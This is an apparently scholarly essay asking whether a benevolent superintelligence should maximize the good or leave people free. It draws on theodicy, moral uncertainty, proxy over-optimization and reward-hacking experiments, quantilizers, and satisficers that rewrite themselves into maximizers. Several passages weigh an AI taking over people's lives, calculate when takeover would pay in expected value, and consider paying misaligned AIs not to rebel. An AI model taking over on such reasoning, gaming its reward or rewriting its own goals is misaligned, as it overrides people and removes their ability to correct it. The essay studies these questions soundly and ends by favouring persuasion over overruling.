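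Lougheed and Blank (2025), in *Rescuing the (open) theistic multiverse against two recent challenges*, reply that God needs to know only all the ways a universe could go, not which way it will go. If any possible outcome is below the threshold, God does not make that universe. If none is, God can safely make it without knowing which outcome will occur, just as a customer who would be happy with any table in the catalogue can safely order one at random.

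This answers Crozat's point about knowledge, but probably no universe with free people is that safe. Crozat imagines that God becomes human to save people and nearly everyone rejects him. Lougheed and Blank suggest that the offer of rescue might be valuable enough to keep the universe above the threshold even if people refuse it. That is hard to believe if the people who refuse go on torturing one another.

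Blank's God would also have to leave out some universes that are almost certain to be good. Monton describes a universe in which 1,000 people each make one free choice between good and evil. The universe will be good overall as long as at least one of them chooses well. If each is as likely to choose well as badly, the chance that all choose badly is less than 1 in 10³⁰¹. A God who insists on certainty could not make this universe, and it is hard to see why a multiverse without it should count as the best.

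Lougheed and Blank also respond to a rival account by Marshall Naylor (2020), which draws on Georg Cantor, the founder of the mathematical theory of infinite sets. On Naylor's account, God is infinitely good and nothing can add to his goodness or reduce it. Every world that includes God is therefore unsurpassable, whatever else it contains. God can make any of them, so he is free and our universe's evils are avoidable. Naylor thinks the multiverse solves the problem of no best world but makes every evil unavoidable, rules out things that seem possible and leaves God no choice.

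Lougheed and Blank ask us to compare a world that contains only happy rabbits with one that contains only rabbits with needles in their eyes. Naylor has to say that neither is better. He admits that his view is counterintuitive but thinks its advantages make up for this. Lougheed and Blank answer that he can't dismiss intuitions so easily, since he appeals to them himself when he says that some evils are avoidable. The rabbit example is a very good reason to reject Naylor's account. But his objections to the multiverse don't depend on that account, and a believer who accepts Kraay's version still has to say that God could not have prevented any of the evils in our universe.

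## Whether a benevolent superintelligence should maximize

Kraay's God decides which universes to make before anyone exists, but a superintelligence would start in a universe that already has billions of people. If it wants what is good for them and knows what that is, should it bring about the best future it can, or let people make a worse one of their own? Real AI systems may be wrong about what is good, which is a separate reason for caution, but the question remains even for a superintelligence that is never wrong.

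### Which arguments about God apply to an AI

Adams's argument that a lesser world wrongs no one covers only people whose existence depends on the choice. Cora could not complain about a happiness of 60, because she would not exist in the best world. But if a woman is already alive when the AI chooses, and it leaves her with a life worth 80 when it could have given her one worth 95, she can complain that she is worse off than she could have been, like Jones's son in the family business.

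Over time, Adams's argument would cover more people. The AI's early decisions would affect who meets whom, so after a few generations almost nobody alive would have existed if it had decided differently. People with worthwhile lives could hardly complain that those decisions had wronged them. But they could still complain about anything the AI did to them after they were conceived.

Grace applies more directly. A utilitarian superintelligence might calculate that it could do the most good by replacing human beings with creatures capable of much more happiness, while a gracious one would go on caring for the people who already existed. Adams's God could not prefer us on the ground that we already existed, because there were no people before creation.

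Rowe's reply to Adams, that a creator who wrongs nobody may still be less than perfectly good, is also less serious here, because believers define God as unsurpassable and nobody defines a superintelligence that way. If it left us with a less than ideal future, we might conclude that a better AI was possible, but we would have no reason to doubt that this one existed.

The argument that there is no best world applies to an AI almost unchanged. If for every future there is a better one, an AI that keeps looking for a better one will never act. An AI has limited resources, so perhaps it could reach only finitely many futures, one of which would be best, but it would still have to find that one. A chess player can know exactly what counts as winning without knowing the best move. Simon's advice to stop searching at a satisfactory option suits an AI, unlike an all-knowing God, because the AI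 could be curing diseases while it looks for a better plan. This justifies ending a search, but not turning down a better future that the AI has already found.

Incomparable futures give the AI a better reason to let people choose. Suppose it finds two unsurpassed futures, one full of music and the other full of mathematics, and neither is better than the other. God had nobody to ask before he created anyone, but an AI can ask the people who will live with the result. If Chang is right that we can create reasons by committing ourselves to something, committing to one future might even give them a reason to prefer it. They may not all have to agree, since different communities could choose different futures. But this is only a reason to let people choose among unsurpassed futures, not to let them choose a worse one.

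### How much a good future could waste

Utilitarians have a strong argument against leaving that room. Suppose the value of the future rises in proportion to the number of happy lives, and a civilization able to settle a thousand planets settles only one. Everyone there may be happy, but the future has only a thousandth of the value it could have had.

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) compares improving the future with ensuring that humanity survives. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he calculates that if humanity would otherwise achieve only 10 per cent of the possible value, raising this to 12.5 per cent would be as good as removing all risk to its survival. The figures fit a 20 per cent risk, because an 80 per cent chance of achieving 12.5 per cent has the same expected value as a certainty of achieving 10 per cent.

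How much value the AI would lose by leaving people alone depends partly on how easily they would reach a very good future. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* describes an "easy eutopia view", on which society would reach a near-best outcome in many possible futures without aiming at any very specific one. If near-best futures are rarer than that, people might still reach one by coming to accept the right moral view, or because those who accept it compromise with everyone else. Otherwise, an AI that leaves the future to people will probably lose most of the value the future could have had.

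Much of this loss, however, consists of happy people who never exist, and on Adams's view nobody has a complaint about that. A utilitarian counts such a loss the same as a loss to someone alive, but a person who thinks complaints matter will want to know how the AI should treat people who already exist.

### A life worth 95 or a life worth 80

Suppose the AI can give each living person a life worth 95 by making all the important decisions for them. If they decide for themselves, their lives will be worth 80 on average. These invented numbers measure everything that makes a life go well except the value of directing it oneself. The AI can't arrange for people to choose freely what it would have chosen for them because, as with Plantinga's Eve, what they would freely choose depends on them.

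There are four different grounds for choosing 80.

1. *Directing your own life is worth more than 15.* If it is worth 20, the self-directed life is worth 100 in total. The AI then leaves people room because that produces the most value, so it is still maximizing.
2. *People have a right to decide.* A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would do her good. Similarly, the AI would wrong people by running their lives without their consent, even if they ended up better off.
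3. *A life worth 80 is enough.* The AI isn't aiming at anything more for people, so it satisfices.
4. *The AI has a special reason to defer.* It may have promised to leave decisions to people, or it may have a role like that of a civil servant, who advises the government but does not replace it. It would like everyone to have 95 but holds back, which is motivated submaximizing.

The claim that 80 is enough is a poor argument for freedom, because it permits the AI to leave people with 80 but gives it no reason to do so. An AI content with 80 could also make every decision for people and give them lives worth 80, leaving them without their freedom or the extra 15.

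The right to decide and the special reason to defer are easier to confuse. The right belongs to people, so it limits what anyone, including other AIs and interfering relatives, may do to them. A promise binds only whoever made it, so if the AI's promise were the only obstacle, a second AI that had promised nothing could take over everyone's life without doing wrong.

Both are more plausible for an AI than for God, because when God chose a world, there were no creatures for him to make promises to or leave in charge of their own lives.

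### If people would do much worse on their own

Now suppose that people who decide for themselves will have lives worth only 20, while the AI can still give them 95.

If self-direction is worth 20, the comparison is now 40 against 95, and the AI should take over. The result reverses only if self-direction is worth more than 75, which is hard to believe for a person whose own decisions have left her ill and friendless. Directing such a life may well be worth less to her than directing a good one.

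If the AI aims only at what is enough, whether it must step in depends on the threshold. With an absolute threshold of 50, a life worth 80 is good enough, but a life worth 20 is not, so the AI has to step in. It would not have to raise people's lives to 95, and might take over only the few decisions that do them the most damage, leaving them with lives worth 50. With a relative threshold of 90 per cent of 95, a life must be worth at least 85.5, so even 80 is not enough.

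Other reasons may outweigh a special reason to defer. Someone who has promised to stay out of a friend's affairs should still call an ambulance if the friend collapses. A loss of 75 for every person alive is a disaster, and few promises seem strong enough to justify allowing it. A role may be harder to set aside than a promise, because a civil servant who seizes power whenever the government makes a terrible mistake has abandoned that role.

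A right to decide may not be absolute either, but it is the reason most likely to hold when the gap is larger. The result may be less bleak than it first appears, because people can waive the right. The AI could tell everyone what they will lose by staying independent and offer to make their decisions. Many people would probably accept, and anyone who refused would at least know what she was giving up. The right also covers only a person's own life. If lives are worth 20 because of wars or neglected children, the AI could stop the wars and protect the children without violating the right.

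Many people would leave others free at 80 and hesitate at 20. This suggests that they value freedom highly but don't put it above everything else or regard it simply as an absolute right.

### Help that leaves nothing to do

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky shows that an AI can control someone's future while appearing to leave it to them. In his example, an extremely powerful AI has the goal of ensuring that you have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 if left alone, so it gives you $250 and does nothing else.

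On one view, you made 99.975 per cent of the money yourself. On another, you did not steer your future, because the AI would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would do nothing. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do. The table gives other possible earnings.

| You earn | Total if the AI makes up the difference | Total if the AI gives a flat $1,000,000 |
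|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat gift is far larger, but it interferes less, because every dollar you earn still makes you a dollar richer. Yudkowsky considers the objection that an AI can hardly help us if we care how it reached its decision as well as what it did. He answers that we sometimes do care. If we want a cure for cancer, it doesn't matter who finds it, but many of us want to direct our own lives, not just believe that we do. He calls this a desire not to be "optimized too hard". One commenter on the post says that what matters is what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less.

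This affects the choice between 95 and 80. If the AI guaranteed everyone a life worth exactly 80 by quietly correcting their mistakes, their decisions would make no difference to how well their lives went. If the lower number is acceptable because people direct their own lives, some people have to be able to end up with 60 and others with 90.

Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could instead give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use. People don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplane. They know that gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so they learn to work with it. Leibniz's God also prefers simple general laws, but mainly for the order and variety they produce, whereas Yudkowsky wants them so that people can plan their lives. Another commenter doubts that the improved rules could be simple. If applying them took intelligence,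 people would again live under the control of a powerful mind.

In his Fun Theory posts of December 2008 and January 2009, Yudkowsky asks what people would enjoy doing in a very good future. He presents his answer as a reply to theodicy, arguing that even a designer who valued freedom and self-reliance could have made a much better world than ours.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) raises a harder question for those who value self-direction. Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which technology can do practically everything better than people can. Nobody needs to work, and even exercising or raising one's own children may have no practical point. People could still adopt goals that require their own effort, as players do in a game. A golfer gains nothing if a machine drops the ball into the hole for her. This suggests that choices can matter to people even when nobody needs them to choose.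 But if only games remained, it would be less obvious that deciding for oneself was worth more than 15.

### Keeping many futures within reach

MacAskill thinks we should not aim directly at a particular ideal society, because people who were confident about their utopias were often badly wrong. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he also rejects the opposite approach of solving one urgent problem after another, because many huge problems will arise at once during the transition to superintelligence and we will have to decide which to solve first.

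MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a stage from which society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still see that a good education will keep her options open. In the same way, he thinks, a society could secure things that are useful whatever it later decides to pursue, such as scientific knowledge, material abundance and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep a wide variety of futures possible and help people reflect on their values.

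MacAskill proposes that people accept something less than the best for now because this gives them a better chance of getting close to the best later, so he is not recommending that we settle for good enough. An AI that already knew what was best would have less reason to wait, but it might still wait if a future were better because people had worked it out for themselves.

Keeping futures open can also conflict with letting people decide. Suppose a large majority votes to adopt one way of life and make it impossible to change. An AI that respected their decision would let them close off the other futures, while one that protected viatopia would stop them. MacAskill wants viatopia's institutions to be hard to overturn, so he seems committed to limiting some choices now to protect later ones.

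### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganized it around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

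Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage closest to the choice between 95 and 80. In it, OpenAI warns that a model would be paternalistic, or worse, if it decided for itself what people really want or "what future society should choose". The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. By this standard, an AI should tell people about the life worth 95 and let them choose 80. It could not overrule them on the grounds that they would have agreed after more thought.

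OpenAI also gave a reason in March 2026, when it wrote that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This reason concerns what a company in OpenAI's position should take upon itself, so it is closer to a special reason to defer than to a right.

Anthropic relies more on character. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), it says it wants its model Claude to have good values and be extremely good at its job, as a person can. It asks Claude to respect people's choices, including ones Claude would not make itself, and to act where it can in ways that people with very different outlooks could reasonably accept. The text also contains some fixed limits. One of them forbids Claude to "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with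 AI 'constitution'* (2026). Such a limit works like a right, because Claude may not cross it even to give everyone a better life.

Both companies are writing for models that can make mistakes, so we can't tell from these documents what they would want from an AI that was never wrong about what is good.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company go further and say AI should "maximize human empowerment". They give this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If the limit worked, there might be no AI able to run everyone's life well enough to offer them 95.

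But even an AI that maximized empowerment might not leave people free. A woman who wants to take permanent vows in a convent is choosing to have fewer choices later. If the AI cared only about how much power people have over their lives, it would have a reason to stop her, whereas an AI that respected her right to decide would let her take them.

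## Moral uncertainty and fragile values as reasons not to optimize

Suppose the superintelligence is unsure what is good, or is sure but wrong because its makers gave it a goal that leaves out part of what matters. Either seems a reason not to push as hard as it can toward the future it ranks highest.

### Hedging between moral theories

Suppose an AI has a credence (degree of belief) of 0.6 in one moral theory and 0.4 in another, and must choose between two options.

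| Option | Worth on theory 1 | Worth on theory 2 | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A standard proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. The AI multiplies an option's worth on each theory by its credence in that theory and adds the results. A gets 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, and B gets 70. The AI should therefore choose B, even though it thinks A is probably the better option.

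The AI is still maximizing when it hedges by choosing B, though someone who accepts theory 1 might think it is settling for good enough. It chooses B only because no other option has a higher expected worth, and it would switch to A if its credence in theory 1 rose above 0.7.

The calculation also assumes that both theories measure worth on the same scale. If a point on theory 1 matters twice as much as a point on theory 2, A gets 120 and B gets 112, so A wins. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) show how much can depend on the choice of scale. They divide credence equally among three utilitarian views that disagree about whether value has upper and lower limits. Their cautious option gives a 90 per cent chance of a happy, free future of modest size, with the remaining 10 per cent split between the best feasible future and extinction. Their ambitious option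 gives a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia.

If we assume that the best future is better than extinction by the same amount on all three views, the cautious option comes out well ahead, and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. If we instead compare the views in pairs, matching each pair on whatever the two seem to have in common, the ambitious option looks much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't draw a strong conclusion about which method is right. Depending on the method it uses, an AI that hedges conscientiously might still take an enormous gamble.

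Hedging can also lead to fanaticism, in which a tiny credence in huge stakes determines the choice. Suppose the AI gives a credence of one in a thousand to a theory on which option C is worth 1,000,000, and C is worthless on every other theory. C's expected worth is 1,000, far more than B's, so the AI would choose C because of a theory it is almost sure is false.

One response is to give every theory a scale of the same size, so that none dominates just because it assigns higher stakes. But if the scale runs from the worst feasible future to the best, the result depends on how big the universe is. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it absurd that someone using this method would then have had to cut the weight of any view that sets no limit on value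 by a factor of more than a billion.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a moral parliament instead. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. The one-in-a-thousand theory gets one delegate in a thousand, however high the stakes would be if it were true. To stop the largest party from ignoring the rest, Bostrom proposed that the delegates bargain as if each motion's chance of passing equalled its share of the vote.

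In the choice between A and B, delegates for theory 1 would then expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88 from a vote, so they would not agree to B for 70 without getting something in return. Delegates for theory 2 could offer their votes on an issue that matters more to theory 1's delegates than to them. A parliament can reach a compromise this way without fanaticism, though each delegate still tries to get as much as possible.

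Uncertainty gives the AI a better reason to go slowly if it can learn more. Suppose it can keep both A and B available until it finds out which theory is true. It will then choose A if theory 1 is true and B if theory 2 is, for an expected worth of 88. Waiting is better than choosing B now as long as the delay reduces the expected worth by less than 18. MacAskill's case for viatopia relies on a similar point.

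But an AI could keep its own options open while still running everyone's life. To give it a reason to leave choices to people, we have to add that people can teach it something or might notice mistakes it can't see.

### A goal with one part missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future can lose almost all its worth if the minds that shape it lack just one part of human values. He imagines a mind that shares nearly all our values but isn't bothered by repetition, so it replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has. A third, which Yudkowsky isn't sure is possible, makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them.

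He would welcome a future unlike the present, even a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thinks even this future would need minds that value things like novelty and experience, and that most possible minds would not value these things.

How much value one omission removes depends on how the parts of value combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six dimensions. This future achieves about 78 per cent of the possible value if the scores are averaged, but only about 2 per cent if they are multiplied.

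Multiplying is very plausible for consciousness, since a universe in which nobody feels anything seems to have little value whatever else it contains. It is less plausible for humour, since a world without jokes would be poorer but hardly worthless. Yudkowsky can accept this, because he says only that more than one possible omission would leave a world with little or no value, not that every omission would.

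If values are this fragile, changes in human values should worry us too. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in 2025, and the economist Robin Hanson replied in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. Hanson suspects they regard changes in our non-AI descendants' values as minor. If so, they would need to explain why a thousand years of cultural change couldn't also remove something essential.

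### Why optimizing part of what matters can backfire

In Yudkowsky's examples, value disappears because no mind cares about it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that an AI may also destroy what its goal leaves out, because doing so frees resources for what the goal includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of these four, but users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality, as a proxy, or stand-in, for total value. The table shows one possible path, with invented numbers that fit the attention limit.

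| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does some good at first, because revenue and engagement quality started very low. After the middle stage, the proxy keeps rising while total value falls, and the designers end up worse off than when they started.

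The theorem says that optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough will make people worse off by any amount you care to name, whatever method the AI uses. The model assumes that people want more of every attribute and that each attribute uses limited resources. The theorem then needs two further conditions:

1. Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad. This is the case, for example, if each attribute matters less and less as it increases, as long as its cost in resources doesn't shrink towards nothing.
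2. At least one attribute that the proxy leaves out can fall low enough.

The table shows why the second condition matters. Its values for diversity and well-being can't go below 0, so total value never falls below 14.1. If well-being could keep falling, and each fall allowed slightly more revenue, the loss would have no limit.

Even under the theorem, an imperfect goal can be useful, since total value rose from 16 to 20 before it fell. The designers would have reached the best possible result if they had stopped the system in the middle, but they could not have told from the proxy when to stop.

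Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore consider two remedies. One is for the AI to leave everything its goal omits unchanged, which is hard if nobody can list those things. The other is for people to keep updating the goal to cover whatever they currently care about most. This works if the AI doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. In the model, an AI that combines both remedies eventually reaches the state that people would most prefer.

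### Experiments on over-optimization

Researchers have measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained weaker proxies to imitate it. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, optimizing answers too much against the proxies eventually lowered the gold score. This happened both when they trained a model to get a high proxy score and when they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score.

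For choosing the best of many answers, they fitted the gold score with the formula *d*(α − β*d*). *d* measures how far the chosen answers are from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gold score rises to 2.5 at *d* = 5 and falls back to 0 at *d* = 10.

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the same decline in performance occurs in methods such as direct preference optimization, which learns from people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers can slow the decline by retraining the reward model on new human feedback, but each round helps less than the one before. Updating the goal is therefore a less effective remedy in these experiments than in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

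*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The chatbot trained on those scores learned to apologize, and it kept doing so until its training collapsed.

The mistake can also be to treat a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach a very valuable goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can reach it again. If the proxy gives even a twentieth of the full reward for staying at a stepping stone to the goal, the agent earns more proxy reward on average by staying there, and never tries to reach the goal.

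Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on feedback from a gold model with 70 billion. They derived an upper limit on how much a given amount of optimization can improve true performance, and proved that this limit is attainable. Their formula explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. They liken the process to picking the best of many random draws using only noisy comparisons. If we time a thousand runners with an unreliable stopwatch, the one with the best recorded time probably ran slower than the stopwatch showed.

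These experiments are good evidence that a proxy becomes less reliable the harder one optimizes it. They don't test Yudkowsky's larger claim about a worthless future, because a chatbot apologizing too much is a much less serious failure.

### Quantilizers and agents that aim for a set level

If the danger comes from pushing a flawed goal too far, designers could limit how hard an AI pushes. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such agent, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the design.

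1. Start with a range of actions that one trusts, such as those a competent person might take, weighted by how likely that person is to take each.
2. Rank the actions by how well they serve the AI's goal.
3. Choose at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping the same relative weights.

If *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer chooses only from the top 1 per cent of actions, and each of those becomes 100 times as likely as before. Suppose the person would do something catastrophic once in a million actions. Even if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1 per cent, the quantilizer will take one only once in 10,000 actions. A maximizer would take a catastrophic action every time if it ranked highest.

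The same reasoning limits the average harm. If the person's actions do $5 of harm on average, the quantilizer's do at most $500. In general, its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted range, even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful. *Explained simply quantilizers* states Taylor's main theorem as saying, roughly, that if we know only that the expected harm from the trusted range is within some limit, we can't do better than a quantilizer. It also compares the idea to current chatbot training, which often penalizes a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

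This protection weakens when good outcomes are rare. If only one human attempt in a million would find a cure for some disease, the quantilizer needs a *q* of about one in a million to have a good chance of finding it, and the limit on its expected harm rises to a million times the human level. MIRI acknowledges that repeated choices also weaken the protection. If an agent makes three decisions in a row with a *q* of 0.01, a disastrous sequence could become a million times as likely (100 × 100 × 100). It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer. In a discussion on its newsletter, Forethought calls training one an open problem.

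Other designs give the AI a target to hit. In *Aspiration-based designs*, Jacobs (2024) introduces SatisfIA, a project on agents that try to meet set constraints instead of maximizing anything. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes the simplest version, in which the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a given number, much as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees instead of making it as warm as possible. But an agent that aims at an expected 100 paperclips could either make 100 or take a one-in-a-million chance of making 100 million, so designers must also specify how it should choose among the ways of hitting its target.

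Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it had bad goals, people might be able to pay it not to rebel, since it would prefer a safe, modest payment to a risky attempt to seize everything. This AI is still a maximizer. The plan probably fails if the AI is powerful enough to be nearly certain that its rebellion would succeed.

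### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

Stuart Armstrong objected in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that an AI content with a certain level of expected value can easily reach it by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer with the same goal will do at least as well by that goal as a satisficer. If the AI can rewrite its own program, this may be simpler than working out a detailed plan.

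A commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, because 9 is enough for her, so her expected number is only 8.5. She can reach her target only by turning herself into a maximizer, because she would then refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises the expected number to 9.

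One reply is that, before the show, Sally could commit herself to a whole plan that includes refusing the 9. She would not have to rewrite herself, but on the show she would act just like a maximizer.

Another is to change her goal so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing, or so that she loses value if she makes too many. The second change would give her a reason not to create a machine that makes as many as possible. Armstrong answers that this Sally is already a maximizer whose goal has a limit. She might still count her paperclips obsessively to become slightly more certain that she had nine.

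MIRI's more promising reply is that maximizing isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, though it may be a good way to satisfice. If the people in the trusted range would almost never hand a decision over to a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely do so either. How rarely depends on *q* and on how common and highly ranked those actions are. If one in 200 of their actions amounts to building a maximizer, and all those actions rank in the top 1 per cent, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 will build a maximizer half the time.

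Armstrong's argument doesn't show that every satisficer will become a maximizer, since one that can already reach its target has no need to change. But nothing in its goal rules out the change, just as an AI whose target was lives worth 80 had no reason to leave people their freedom. A designer who wants a limited AI has to forbid the dangerous methods as well as lower the target.

### If good futures are a narrow target

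So far, fragile values have been a reason for an AI to hold back. But if it is easy to miss a good future by optimizing for the wrong thing, people may also miss it on their own.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people are free and wonderfully happy, nature flourishes and nobody fights wars. They argue that even this future could fall far short. Its inhabitants might, for instance, mistreat vast numbers of conscious digital beings or be mistaken about what makes a life go well.

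They call a moral view fussy if it counts only a narrow range of futures as achieving at least half the value of the best feasible one. A view that value rises in proportion to resources is fussy, because even a perfect society in one galaxy would leave about 20 billion other galaxies unused.

Setting an upper limit on value may not help. Suppose one solar system full of good lives provides more than half of the maximum value, and bad lives count against the future in the same way, on a separate scale. A civilization spread over 10²² stars then loses more than half of the possible value if even one part in 10²² of it is bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill think only quite specific views avoid being fussy, and that those views have serious problems.

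Their argument assumes that for any two futures, either one is better or the two are equally good. They admit that this is a substantial assumption. If a future full of music and a future full of mathematics are incomparable, we can't say what fraction of the best future's value either achieves. The target might then be much wider than they think.

A narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers build aeroplanes all the time. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that most people are unlikely to aim at the best future in this way. If there is an objective moral truth, it may be so strange that people don't want to act on it. If there isn't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones, even after much thought.

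Trade offers more hope. People who want a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, while those who want as many happy lives as possible could have the other galaxies. Both groups would then get nearly everything they wanted. But threats could undo these gains, and a small group that seized power might have no reason to trade. Taking all this into account, MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future's expected value is only 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be.

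### Weighing the two inferences

Suppose people on their own would achieve 8 per cent of the possible value. An AI that takes over and optimizes would achieve all of it if its idea of the good is right, and none if it is wrong. If only expected value matters, the AI should take over whenever it is more than 8 per cent likely to be right, even if it would prefer to hold back and thinks it is probably wrong.

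The result changes if a mistaken AI could do worse than nothing. If the future it created would be worth −20 per cent, the AI has to be more than 23 per cent likely to be right. The result also changes if the AI could instead advise people who can correct it. If that would achieve 30 per cent, an AI that takes over needs at least a 30 per cent chance of being right, and more if its mistakes could do worse than nothing. The AI would also have to estimate that chance itself, and whatever distorted its values might distort the estimate too.

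Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a gamble with the higher expected value may still be wrong to take, because it imposes such large risks on other people.

Both inferences start from the idea that few possible futures are good. Yudkowsky never took fragility as a reason to stop steering, and he ends his essay with the warning "Let go of the steering wheel, and the Future crashes." The research on proxies is a strong reason not to give an AI a fixed goal and let it optimize without correction. *No Easy Eutopia* is a reason for the AI not to stand aside completely. An AI can take both into account by helping people think, preventing seizures of power and other irreversible changes, and acting slowly enough for people to correct it.

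This compromise relies on people to recognize what is missing. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model they can, because the best state is the one they most prefer. If Forethought is right, people may prefer the wrong things even after long reflection, and their corrections could then steer the AI away from the best future. An AI that believed this had happened should still try to persuade people rather than overrule them, because its belief might come from the flaw they were trying to correct.
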